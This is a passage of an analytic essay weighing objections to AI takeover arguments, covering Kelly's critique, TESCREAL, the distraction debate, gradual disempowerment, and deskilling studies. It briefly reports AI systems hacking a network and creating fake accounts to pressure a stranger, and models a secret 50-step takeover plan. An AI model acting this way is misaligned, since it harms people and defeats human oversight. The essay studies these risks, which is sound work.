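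*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a short blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, replies that all five claims could be true and a machine could still outperform us. A centre fielder in baseball has to run, throw and hit, among other things. Any professional is better than the blogger at all of these, so nobody needs to combine them into one number to see who is the better player. A reader objected that we know what a centre fielder has to do but have no agreed list for intelligence. That is a fair point about intelligence in general, but premise 1 has its own list of kinds of work, and people can compare a machine with experts at each one.

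Kelly's best defence is that engineers cannot improve every dimension at once, so a do-everything mind will lose to specialists. He predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay on gwern.net, answers that the trade-offs in human thinking come from biology and need not bind a machine. For instance, a brain has to fit inside a skull, but a data centre can add another building. GPT-6.2 Astra is also evidence against Kelly's argument. It broke into the institute's network, and Aaronson reports that it generated the main ideas of a paper that solved a decades-old problem about connecting the points of a graph with the lowest total weight. Hacking and graph theory are both technical, but a trade-off that kept machines narrow should have stopped one model from doing both.

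He also asked what evidence we have that humans are not already at the maximum. We now have plenty of evidence that they are not when it comes to finding proofs. His claim about material does not affect the takeover argument, because he says only that a *human-like* mind needs human-like tissue, and the argument does not require such a mind.

Kelly has a stronger case against "thinkism", the belief that progress needs only more intelligence. Nobody can cure cancer by reading every paper and thinking hard, because the missing facts have to come from experiments. The proofs of 2026 do not count against him, since mathematics is the one science in which thinking is nearly enough. Defenders of premise 6 would make the same mistake if they assumed that out-thinking everybody is enough to win, because a better plan does not speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

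### Would a few strengths be enough?

A takeover does not require a system to be better than humans at everything. A weakness matters only if the plan depends on the missing ability and the system cannot make up for it. A system could, for example, steal money through hacking and pay people to do what it does badly. Several systems with different strengths could also work together. Kelly himself says that machines as a class can beat every human physical achievement, although no single machine can.

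Uneven ability is still a real protection. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI will combine superhuman insight with surprising errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. Suppose a secret plan has 50 steps, and the system carries out each one without a noticeable error 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole plan stays secret with a probability of

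0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

In mathematics, a program that fails nine times out of ten can still be extremely useful, because people can easily discard the failures. But a failed attempt to seize power would alert everyone to the danger. The 2026 record therefore makes such systems look readier for a takeover than they are, even where the skills are the same.

Noesis, in Stiegler's sense, includes interpreting, judging goals and breaking with habit, and a takeover would need these to different degrees. A system would have to break with habit at least enough to find moves its opponents had not prepared for, and it would have to interpret what people were likely to do. It would not have to judge whether its goal was worth pursuing, and a program that never did would be more dangerous for that reason. Premise 3 is that such a program is possible. If Stiegler meant that nothing counts as thought unless it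 also judges goals, he may be right, but that is a claim about what to call thought and does not limit what a machine can do.

It is harder to say whether developers can train strategy and persuasion as they have trained mathematics. A proof checker can check a proof in minutes and is almost never wrong. Nobody has a similar tool for a diplomatic plan, which may take years to succeed or fail and may succeed by luck. This is a much better reason to doubt premise 1 than the claim that programs only average, and it applies most strongly to strategy. Persuasion is easier to measure because a website can immediately record whether somebody clicked, paid or stayed. The commercial platforms that Alombert criticises already collect enormous numbers of these results, and a developer could use them as rewards.

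## Does the ideology behind the fear count against the argument?

Alombert explains the fear of superintelligence partly by the beliefs and interests of Silicon Valley, and other critics have taken this approach much further. They make three claims that are easy to confuse: that the fear has suspect origins, that it serves the companies building AI, and that it distracts people from the harm AI already does. All three could be true and the forecast could still be correct. An engineer who warns that a bridge is about to collapse may be right even if she had an unreliable teacher, hopes to win the repair contract, and has drawn attention away from a school roof that already needs repair.

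### Canguilhem, the pause letter and Yuk Hui

Alombert takes the French form of the charge from Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher of science who supervised Simondon's thesis on technical objects. In a 1980 lecture, "Le cerveau et la pensée" ("The brain and thought"), Canguilhem complained about phrases such as "conscious machine" and "artificial intelligence". He accepted that scientists may use a computer as a model of the brain to find ideas to test. But he thought advertising had taken over their metaphors and turned a research model into propaganda. In a passage Alombert quotes, he said the propaganda's purpose was "to hide the presence of decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine".

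Describing a decision as the work of a machine can hide the people responsible for it. When a bank tells a customer that the algorithm has refused her loan, she has nobody to argue with, although someone at the bank chose the data and the cut-off and could change both. The sentence "AI will take control" can hide people in the same way. The takeover argument doesn't, because premise 1 is about developers who build and deploy dangerous systems unless somebody prevents it.

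According to Alombert, the open letter of March 2023 contains the mythology that Canguilhem described. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, quote the letter's warning about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". These minds closely resemble the robot that Simondon called a myth.

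However, the letter also asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda and untruth, which is one of Alombert's own fears. It said that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", so it drew attention to the decision-makers rather than hiding them. It also said that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control these systems. This claim is roughly premise 4, and it is just as worrying if we replace "minds" with "programs".

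Yuk Hui, a philosopher who studied with Stiegler, wrote about the same wave of alarm in "ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines" (e-flux Journal, 2023). Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world. Hui argues that people fit AI into an inherited story about the end of history, in which the machine replaces the human. He would rather suspend the habit of picturing machines as humans than suspend AI development, and he wants a culture in which people use machines as prostheses to develop their own abilities.

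Hui also criticises people who dismiss computers as clockwork. He argues that modern machines are recursive, meaning they feed their results back into their own operation. His argument therefore gives little support to anyone who rejects premise 2 on the grounds that a program merely carries out fixed steps. His comparison with religion doesn't refute the forecast either, because a warning can sound religious and still concern a real danger. For example, Dupuy deliberately writes as a prophet of doom would about nuclear war, which existing warheads make possible.

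Bareis and colleagues offer some systematic evidence for the French complaint about language. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 for articles on AI and existential risk, and kept 81 of the 233 results after screening. They found that many of these articles describe AI in human terms, including one that predicts AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Alombert's criticism applies to such work. But the review covers only peer-reviewed articles, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. The review therefore gives little idea of how often the argument's best-known defenders make this mistake.

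### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres give a longer account of where the fear comes from. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they ask why so many rich organisations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to perform almost any intellectual task. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they studied the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build AGI, and named them TESCREAL after their initials.

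Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to the paper, sets out what each ideology teaches and how Gebru and Torres connect it with eugenics:

| Ideology | Central belief | Connection with eugenics |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become more than human | Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 |
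| Extropianism | Technology and free markets can expand intelligence and lifespan without limit | In 1996, leading figures on the movement's mailing list ranked races by intelligence |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon bring a complete break in history | A 2002 paper by Bostrom lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people have more children, among existential risks |
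| Cosmism | Posthuman beings will spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "AGI", wanted to create a "transhuman AGI" |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | Leading figures approvingly cite Charles Murray, whom Gebru and Torres associate with scientific racism |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people that partly depended on IQ |
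| Longtermism | The far future matters more than almost anything happening today | Bostrom wrote that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" |

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who hoped to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used its programme as a model. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. Gebru and Torres include transhumanism in this second wave, although transhumanists say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first.

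They also point out that some of the same people funded both the warnings about AI and the companies building it. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, now called MIRI, and invested early in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report, gave OpenAI $30 million. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year.

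Gebru and Torres think this is no coincidence, because the promise of paradise and the threat of doom both make AGI seem like the most important project in history. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, adds that members of this movement are building AGI despite fearing an apocalypse, and that this fear gives them a reason to build it first. The paper also argues that the humanity they promise to save does not really include Black and other marginalised people.

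Some of the seven connections are much stronger than others. Huxley's presidency links transhumanism directly to organised eugenics, and the mailing-list messages are evidence of racism among early Extropians. But Goertzel's ambition is linked to eugenics only through transhumanism, Bostrom's remark about massacres is shocking for a different reason, and effective altruism began as a campaign against global poverty.

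According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014), the word "eugenics" literally means "good birth", which every parent might want, but it also recalls forced sterilisation and mass murder. If Gebru and Torres use it for enhancements that adults freely choose, they also need to show that those enhancements share what was wrong with the older programmes. They try to do so by arguing that the same discriminatory attitudes remain common in the movement.

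### The case against systems without a defined job

Gebru and Torres's technical argument doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a product against a description of what it should do and under what conditions. AGI is supposed to do everything everywhere, and its builders don't agree on a definition. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, while another definition requires a program with its own thoughts and worries. Gebru and Torres call such systems *unscoped* and conclude that nobody can design adequate safety tests for them.

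Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had made it produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres also list harms to people far from Silicon Valley. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. A start-up that translates Ethiopian languages lost potential investors who believed that OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although their models performed badly in those languages.

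The conclusion about testing is slightly too strong. Testers can check a general system for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking, without listing everything it might do. But they can easily miss a danger nobody thought of, as in the July 2026 incident, when Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a stranger. This happened during an exercise with a narrow goal, so a well-defined task is not enough to make a general system well defined.

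Gebru and Torres therefore strengthen the takeover argument without meaning to. If nobody can test a general system properly, developers will struggle to find out whether it has the goals they intended, as premise 4 claims. The history they recount also supports premise 1, because people who believe that AGI will bring paradise may build it even if narrow programs would earn more money.

They recommend well-defined systems that engineers can test for a stated purpose. Alombert wants small models for specific tasks, and some people who fear a takeover also want powerful tools instead of general agents. All three could support the same law for different reasons.

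The French critics differ more from Gebru and Torres about causes. Canguilhem blamed a scientific metaphor that had spread into advertising, and Hui blames an old religious way of thinking about history. These are broad cultural explanations, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against them. Gebru and Torres name people, organisations and grants, so a historian can check whether the grants were made. They also propose a narrower remedy, which an engineer could follow on her next project, whereas Alombert wants new business models and a different relationship between people and their tools.

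### Replies to the thesis

The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh answered an early version of the thesis in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023). They object that it treats people who often disagree as a single movement and overlooks the left-wing ones. Socialists have also hoped that technology would free people from disease and drudgery. This is a fair objection to the word "bundle", but it doesn't refute the thesis, because a few rich people among them could still determine what companies build.

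Gebru and Torres partly anticipate the objection. They say that not everyone who works on AGI holds these beliefs and that many researchers have never heard of them. They claim only that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI.

The thesis explains the race to build AGI better than it explains the fear of a takeover. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, part of a series that Torres edited, traces AI's boosters and its "doomers" to common origins. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s, with older roots in eugenics and Russian Cosmism. But the fear of a takeover was voiced decades before the movement began. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". His wartime colleague Jack Good described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, as Grba (2025) recounts in *Insidious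 Imaginaries*.

Torres is also an example of a critic who rejects longtermism but takes extinction by a misaligned superintelligence seriously. In a 2025 article for bioethicists, Torres asks whether such an extinction would be bad, and why. Some philosophers think the only harm would be in how people die, others also count the loss of what humanity might have become, and a few think a world without people would be better. Torres concludes that almost everyone, including most of the last group, would consider the murder of everyone on Earth extremely bad.

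A response published in 2026 accuses Torres of labelling as eugenics whatever Torres wants to criticise. Its example is an article in which two philosophers asked what to do if human extinction were already imminent and unavoidable. They suggested that creating silicon-based successors that preserved something of human value would be better than doing nothing. Torres discussed the article under the heading "digital eugenics", a term Torres elsewhere uses for people who want to do away with biology. The two philosophers did not recommend that, so the label is misleading in at least this case.

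### When the origin of a belief matters

According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a comparison of the AI ethics and alignment communities, some ethics researchers argue that TESCREAL ideas undermine both the moral and the intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. These charges differ, because racism among a movement's founders is a good reason to ask whom it will protect but does not by itself make its claims about machines false.

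The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is poor evidence about benzene, but chemists accept the ring because of later experiments. Similarly, nobody can refute Turner and colleagues' theorem about switching off by finding out who paid for it. A critic has to find an error in the proof or show that real systems don't meet the theorem's conditions.

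Origins do matter when we believe something only because we trust the person who told us. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to some danger, and then the head of an AI company warns about it. If he would issue the warning with a probability of 80% whether or not the danger was real, because it makes his product sound powerful, she has learned nothing:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 10%

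Now suppose an employee gives up a well-paid job in order to warn people, and that such a resignation has a 20% chance of happening if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it isn't:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 31%

I have invented these numbers only to show the pattern.

 

If a speaker would have given a warning whether or not it was true, the warning gives the reader no reason to raise or lower their estimate of the risk. Discovering a selfish motive therefore weakens the warning as evidence but does not show that it is false.

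How much this matters depends on the premise. Readers can check the reasoning behind the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence for themselves. Evidence about what AI systems do comes partly from the companies that sell them, so readers have good reason to want outside testers, such as those who investigated the July incident. Trust matters most for premise 6, because nobody has seen a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. Readers who can't judge that premise themselves have to rely partly on the estimates of people such as Hinton and Carlsmith.

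An ideology could also supply a hidden premise. Longtermism would do this if a takeover mattered only because of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Carlsmith put the chance of a takeover by 2070 at 5.4%. Suppose that only one takeover in ten killed everybody, and count only the 8 billion or so people alive now:

8 billion × 0.054 × 0.1 ≈ 43 million deaths on average

Someone who cares nothing for the far future still has a reason to worry about that number, if she accepts the estimates behind it.

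Grba's paper shows why critics should separate an argument's origins from its merits. Grba traces speculation about AI to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of the technology industry, but these origins don't show whether the argument's premises are true. Grba also objects that a program built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. That objection is about how machines would behave, so defenders have to answer it with instrumental convergence rather than by questioning Grba's motives.

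### Who benefits from the warnings?

The question of motives became more urgent in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development. By 14 September, Linternaute's *Anthropic et Open AI* (2026) was reporting that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Grok wanted a slowdown.

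French critics replied within weeks. NVO's *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), an article in a trade-union magazine, calls the danger to human existence a belief that research has repeatedly refuted, and says this belief lets technology giants steer democratic debate and influence regulation. The next day, Fourquet and Cattan (2026) argued in *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?* that the real dangers of AI are those that threaten democracy.

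Calling the argument about misaligned superintelligence "refuted" goes too far. Bareis and colleagues are highly critical of the literature on existential risk, but they write that its scenarios can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that systematically argues the case against existential risk from AI.

The suspicion about motives is more reasonable. A company that calls its product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, and strict rules may be easier for a rich company to meet than for a small competitor. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says that AGI's builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Globaia points out that Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and founded the AI company xAI about three months later.

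But people who dismiss the risk of extinction can also have interests at stake. *L'idée que l'IA pourrait mettre fin à l'humanité est une absurdité totale* takes its title from Jensen Huang, who called the idea that AI could end humanity a total absurdity. Huang runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips to AI companies in a slowdown. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, writes that everyone telling the extinction story "is selling you something", and then promises the most magical age in human history. If a financial motive were enough to discredit a claim, it would discredit both the warnings and the reassurances.

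Samrat X and Sharma (2026) handle this better in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. They suspect that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for supporting a slowdown, but also warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

### Does the fear distract from present harm?

Critics who say that existential warnings distract people usually have specific harms in mind, such as biased software, disinformation and the loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' argument from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to direct public attention to the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI causes today.

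They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether the effect would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm, so the alarm need not have caused the investment. Executives are prominent in this debate, as they are in debates about other industries, but tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

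To assess the effect on politicians, Swoboda and colleagues look at California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but grant that some trade-offs are possible. For instance, removing biased material from training data may help people now but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

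The California example is weaker than it looks, because a bill can take up legislators' time and attention even if the governor vetoes it. Bareis and colleagues report critics' complaints that such proposals have steered American debate toward speculative threats. One of Swoboda's co-authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. By the reasoning above, this justifies checking their evidence but not rejecting their conclusion.

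Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. Those who read the catastrophic headlines worried more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harm. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harm than about existential risk.

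This is good evidence that people can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another. It is weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited time and money. A parliament has only so many sitting days, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on alignment cannot spend the same million on investigating biased software. To measure that kind of distraction, researchers would have to follow budgets and agendas over several years.

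Proof that fear of a takeover distracts people from other harms wouldn't refute any of the six premises, because it would concern how people spend their attention and not what machines will do. If attention is scarce, a campaign against chatbots in schools could also distract people from a takeover, and we can't tell which distraction is worse without comparing the two dangers. Some measures address both kinds of danger. For example, outside testers can check a model before its release for bias against job applicants and for signs that it deceives its developers.

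## Could the loss of human knowledge lead to a loss of control?

Stiegler and Alombert fear above all that people are giving up their knowledge to machines. This is a separate danger from a takeover unless people also need that knowledge to stay in control. They probably do, since it is hard to correct a system that nobody understands. The inference from lost skill to lost control has four steps:

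1. People hand over judgements to AI systems, such as which patients need a biopsy or which applicants should get a loan.
2. They lose the skill of judging because they no longer practise it, and newcomers never acquire it.
3. Eventually nobody can check the systems' work or do it without them.
4. People still give the orders, but they can no longer correct the systems or manage without them. They have lost control, although nobody seized it.

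Stiegler calls the second step proletarianization. Neither he nor Alombert turns the whole sequence into an argument about takeover. If the loss were permanent, it would count as a takeover, though it would look more like the long decline that Dupuy came to fear than like a coup.

### Where the inference is weak

People do not always lose a skill when they delegate a task. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a mathematical model of AI use, defines a person's debt as the work she has produced with AI that she could not reproduce, verify or correct by herself. She adds nothing to this debt if she uses AI as a tutor or checker and still has to reason through the problem, and she can reduce it by practising without AI. Stiegler made nearly the same distinction when he said that the harm begins only when nobody has to internalise the knowledge again.

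One person's ignorance also matters little if somebody else knows. Most passengers cannot fly a plane, but airlines remain under human control because pilots, engineers and accident investigators can judge one another's work. The third step therefore requires the experts to lose their understanding too. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a researcher named Storey uses "cognitive debt" to mean the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its own software. The team's members may be as clever as before, but they have accepted so much code without studying it that nobody can explain how the whole thing works. This kind of ignorance would be especially dangerous at an AI company, where the people who lose track of the code must also keep the system under control.

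Experts can also disappear because nobody replaces them. Suppose a country has 1,000 radiologists, loses 40 a year to retirement and stops training new ones because everyone expects machines to take over. After 15 years it has 400 left. If it then resumes training, which takes 12 years, the first new radiologist qualifies in year 27, two years after the last old one retired.

Even experts who keep their skill may not use it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, suggests that doctors may find it safer to agree with an AI system, because a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision. A hospital could then lose control of its diagnoses even though its doctors were still able to make them.

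The last step has a different problem, because a takeover is permanent and lost skills can usually be recovered. The country in the example could bring in radiologists from abroad or rebuild the profession from textbooks. Recovery would be slow and some patients would suffer, but it would happen as long as the country's people could still decide to take these steps. The inference is therefore incomplete without a reason why they could not make that decision.

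### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer such a reason in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without human work. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and a government that relies on human soldiers cannot enforce orders that every soldier would refuse. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, any state could become like this.

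Competition would push institutions in this direction. A company that pays people to check every decision is slower than a rival that does not, and a government that keeps humans in its army or civil service may fear a neighbour that has replaced them. The companies that gain can then spend their money on changing laws and opinions in their favour. People as a whole could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none sought power.

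In this account, people lose control because nobody needs them, whether or not they have forgotten anything. A thousand excellent translators have no influence over a ministry that no longer employs translators. Losing skills still contributes to the loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in abilities that machines are about to take over, which makes automation harder to avoid, as with the radiologists. They also expect AI work to become too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee. Preserving today's skills would not let people keep up.

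Kulveit and colleagues disagree with the French critics about what machines can do. They assume that AI could replace human thinking in nearly every role. A calculator does the arithmetic while its user decides which sum to do, but they expect AI systems to make that decision too. Alombert holds that interpretation and decision cannot be automated. If she is right, institutions will still need people for both, and those people will keep some power over the institutions. Her view of machines is therefore a reason to doubt gradual disempowerment, even though her account of lost skill seems to support it.

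But a bank can put a program in charge of decisions that the program cannot make well. Alombert's view then implies a different danger, that institutions will rely on bad judgement and will have lost the people who could improve it.

### Collapse without a superintelligence

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how such dangers could build up. A *decisive* risk is one of a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a misaligned superintelligence seizing control. An *accumulative* risk consists of many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society until a shock causes it to collapse permanently. Accumulative risks do not require a superintelligence, so a pharmacologist can accept them without accepting any claim about machine minds.

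Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Fake recordings and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices have given criminals new ways into networks, surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments cannot restore order because people no longer trust anything they hear. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

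Alombert's fear that people will stop believing anything fits easily into this story. The scenario shows how the harms could combine, but not how likely that is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. Connection does spread a collapse further, but it also lets unaffected regions send help, and the world recovered from most of the disruption Covid-19 caused.

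A collapse would not be a takeover either. Nobody would be in control afterwards, including the machines, which need electricity too. The three dangers differ in what AI has to be able to do and in how people lose:

| Danger | What AI must be able to do | How people lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Defeat organised human opposition | AI systems with the wrong goals seize power |
| Gradual disempowerment | Replace people in most kinds of work | Institutions stop needing people, so people lose their influence |
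| Accumulative collapse | Disrupt several institutions at once | Weakened institutions fail together and cannot recover |

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both gradual accounts leave out resistance. He points out that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes matters worse, but hardly any that would slow this down. People form opinions about a new technology, organise against it and sometimes stop it. He borrows an image from the historian Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

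This is a good reason to doubt that societies will slide quietly into disaster. It is less fair as a criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and argue that competitors will displace those who resist. Jedlička's forecast isn't very comforting either, because he expects major social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. The timing of resistance also matters, because a strike works while an employer needs the strikers, and people who wait until machines can do their jobs may have waited too long.

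### The evidence that AI use weakens skill

Alombert's main evidence is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a preprint by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers had 54 people write essays in three sessions. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third used no tools. Electrodes on the participants' scalps recorded their brains' electrical activity as they wrote. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly the signals at different electrodes are related. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

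Eighteen participants came back for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote alone and those who had written alone used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed reduced brain connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a lack of engagement. Alombert cites the study as evidence of "atrophie cérébrale" (brain atrophy) and says that users find it very hard to return to normal brain activity. Both claims go far beyond the data. Atrophy is a wasting of tissue, which electrodes on the scalp cannot detect. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, so they may have lacked practice without having lost any ability.

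Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in their *Comment on* the preprint that it needed about 159 participants to detect moderate effects reliably. They also found that it reports one fourth-session result in opposite directions on different pages. The search-engine group quoted its essays no worse than the group without tools, which is hard to explain if every kind of delegation creates a debt. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports scientists' warnings against reading too much into such a small experiment. The preprint makes it plausible that people remember little of a text they did not write, but it cannot show lasting damage.

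A study of Polish doctors concerns a skill closer to the one an overseer would need. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find growths in the bowel. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compares the doctors' unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

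Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

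The doctors may not have lost any skill. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

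AI also helps these doctors while it is switched on. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which it raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a similar benefit for doctors of every skill level in a US study of more than 334,000 examinations. Suppose that AI adds 8.1 points when it is on and costs 6.0 when it is off. If *p* is the share of examinations with AI, the average rate rises when

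8.1*p* > 6.0(1 − *p*), so *p* > 43%

A hospital that used AI in most examinations would then find more adenomas overall, even though its doctors had become worse at finding them without it. The hospital could reasonably accept that trade-off. If every hospital did, patients everywhere would be better off until the system failed or somebody needed to switch it off.

### Studies of skill are not studies of oversight

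Loss of skill could also reinforce itself. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and technology students and proposed a cycle in which students who keep delegating become less able to work alone, so they delegate more. This cycle would be a small-scale example of the first two steps of the inference, but a survey does not test whether anyone's ability has fallen.

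The colonoscopy results fit Stiegler's idea of the pharmakon much better than they fit Alombert's language of atrophy, because the same tool helps doctors while it is on and may make them perform worse when it is off.

None of these researchers measured whether institutions can oversee AI. A student's essay is weak evidence of whether a regulator would notice that a trading system had begun to hide its losses. Even the Polish study, which tested how well doctors worked without AI, did not test how well they caught its mistakes. Researchers could test oversight directly by planting errors in a system's output, counting how many the staff find, and repeating the test over several years. A hospital or a tax office could also switch off its AI for a week and see which services stop. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other signs, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems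 make and how well people can still understand new laws.

### Why writing and calculators did not end human control

People have delegated mental work for thousands of years without losing control to their tools. Literate societies built courts, sciences and parliaments with writing, which the king in Plato's Phaedrus feared would ruin memory. Many adults would struggle with long division, but nobody thinks they have lost control to calculators. Anyone who predicts a different result with AI has to explain what has changed.

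One change is that people can give up judgement as well as calculation. Someone who forgets long division can still estimate an answer and notice that three coffees should not cost £900, so she keeps the judgement needed to catch the machine's errors. A manager who asks one AI system for a plan and a second to check it keeps much less of that judgement. Alombert described an extreme case to Verdier and Lemoine, in which one program writes the instructions for another, which writes the instructions for a third, and nobody interprets anything along the way.

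AI has also spread faster than writing did. In the same conversation, Lemoine pointed out that almost 3,000 years passed between the invention of writing around 3300 BC and Socrates' questions about it. Societies had time to build schools and libraries around writing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and many teachers had to deal with it within the same school year. A few companies also own the systems and can change them overnight, whereas nobody could alter the alphabet after people had learned it.

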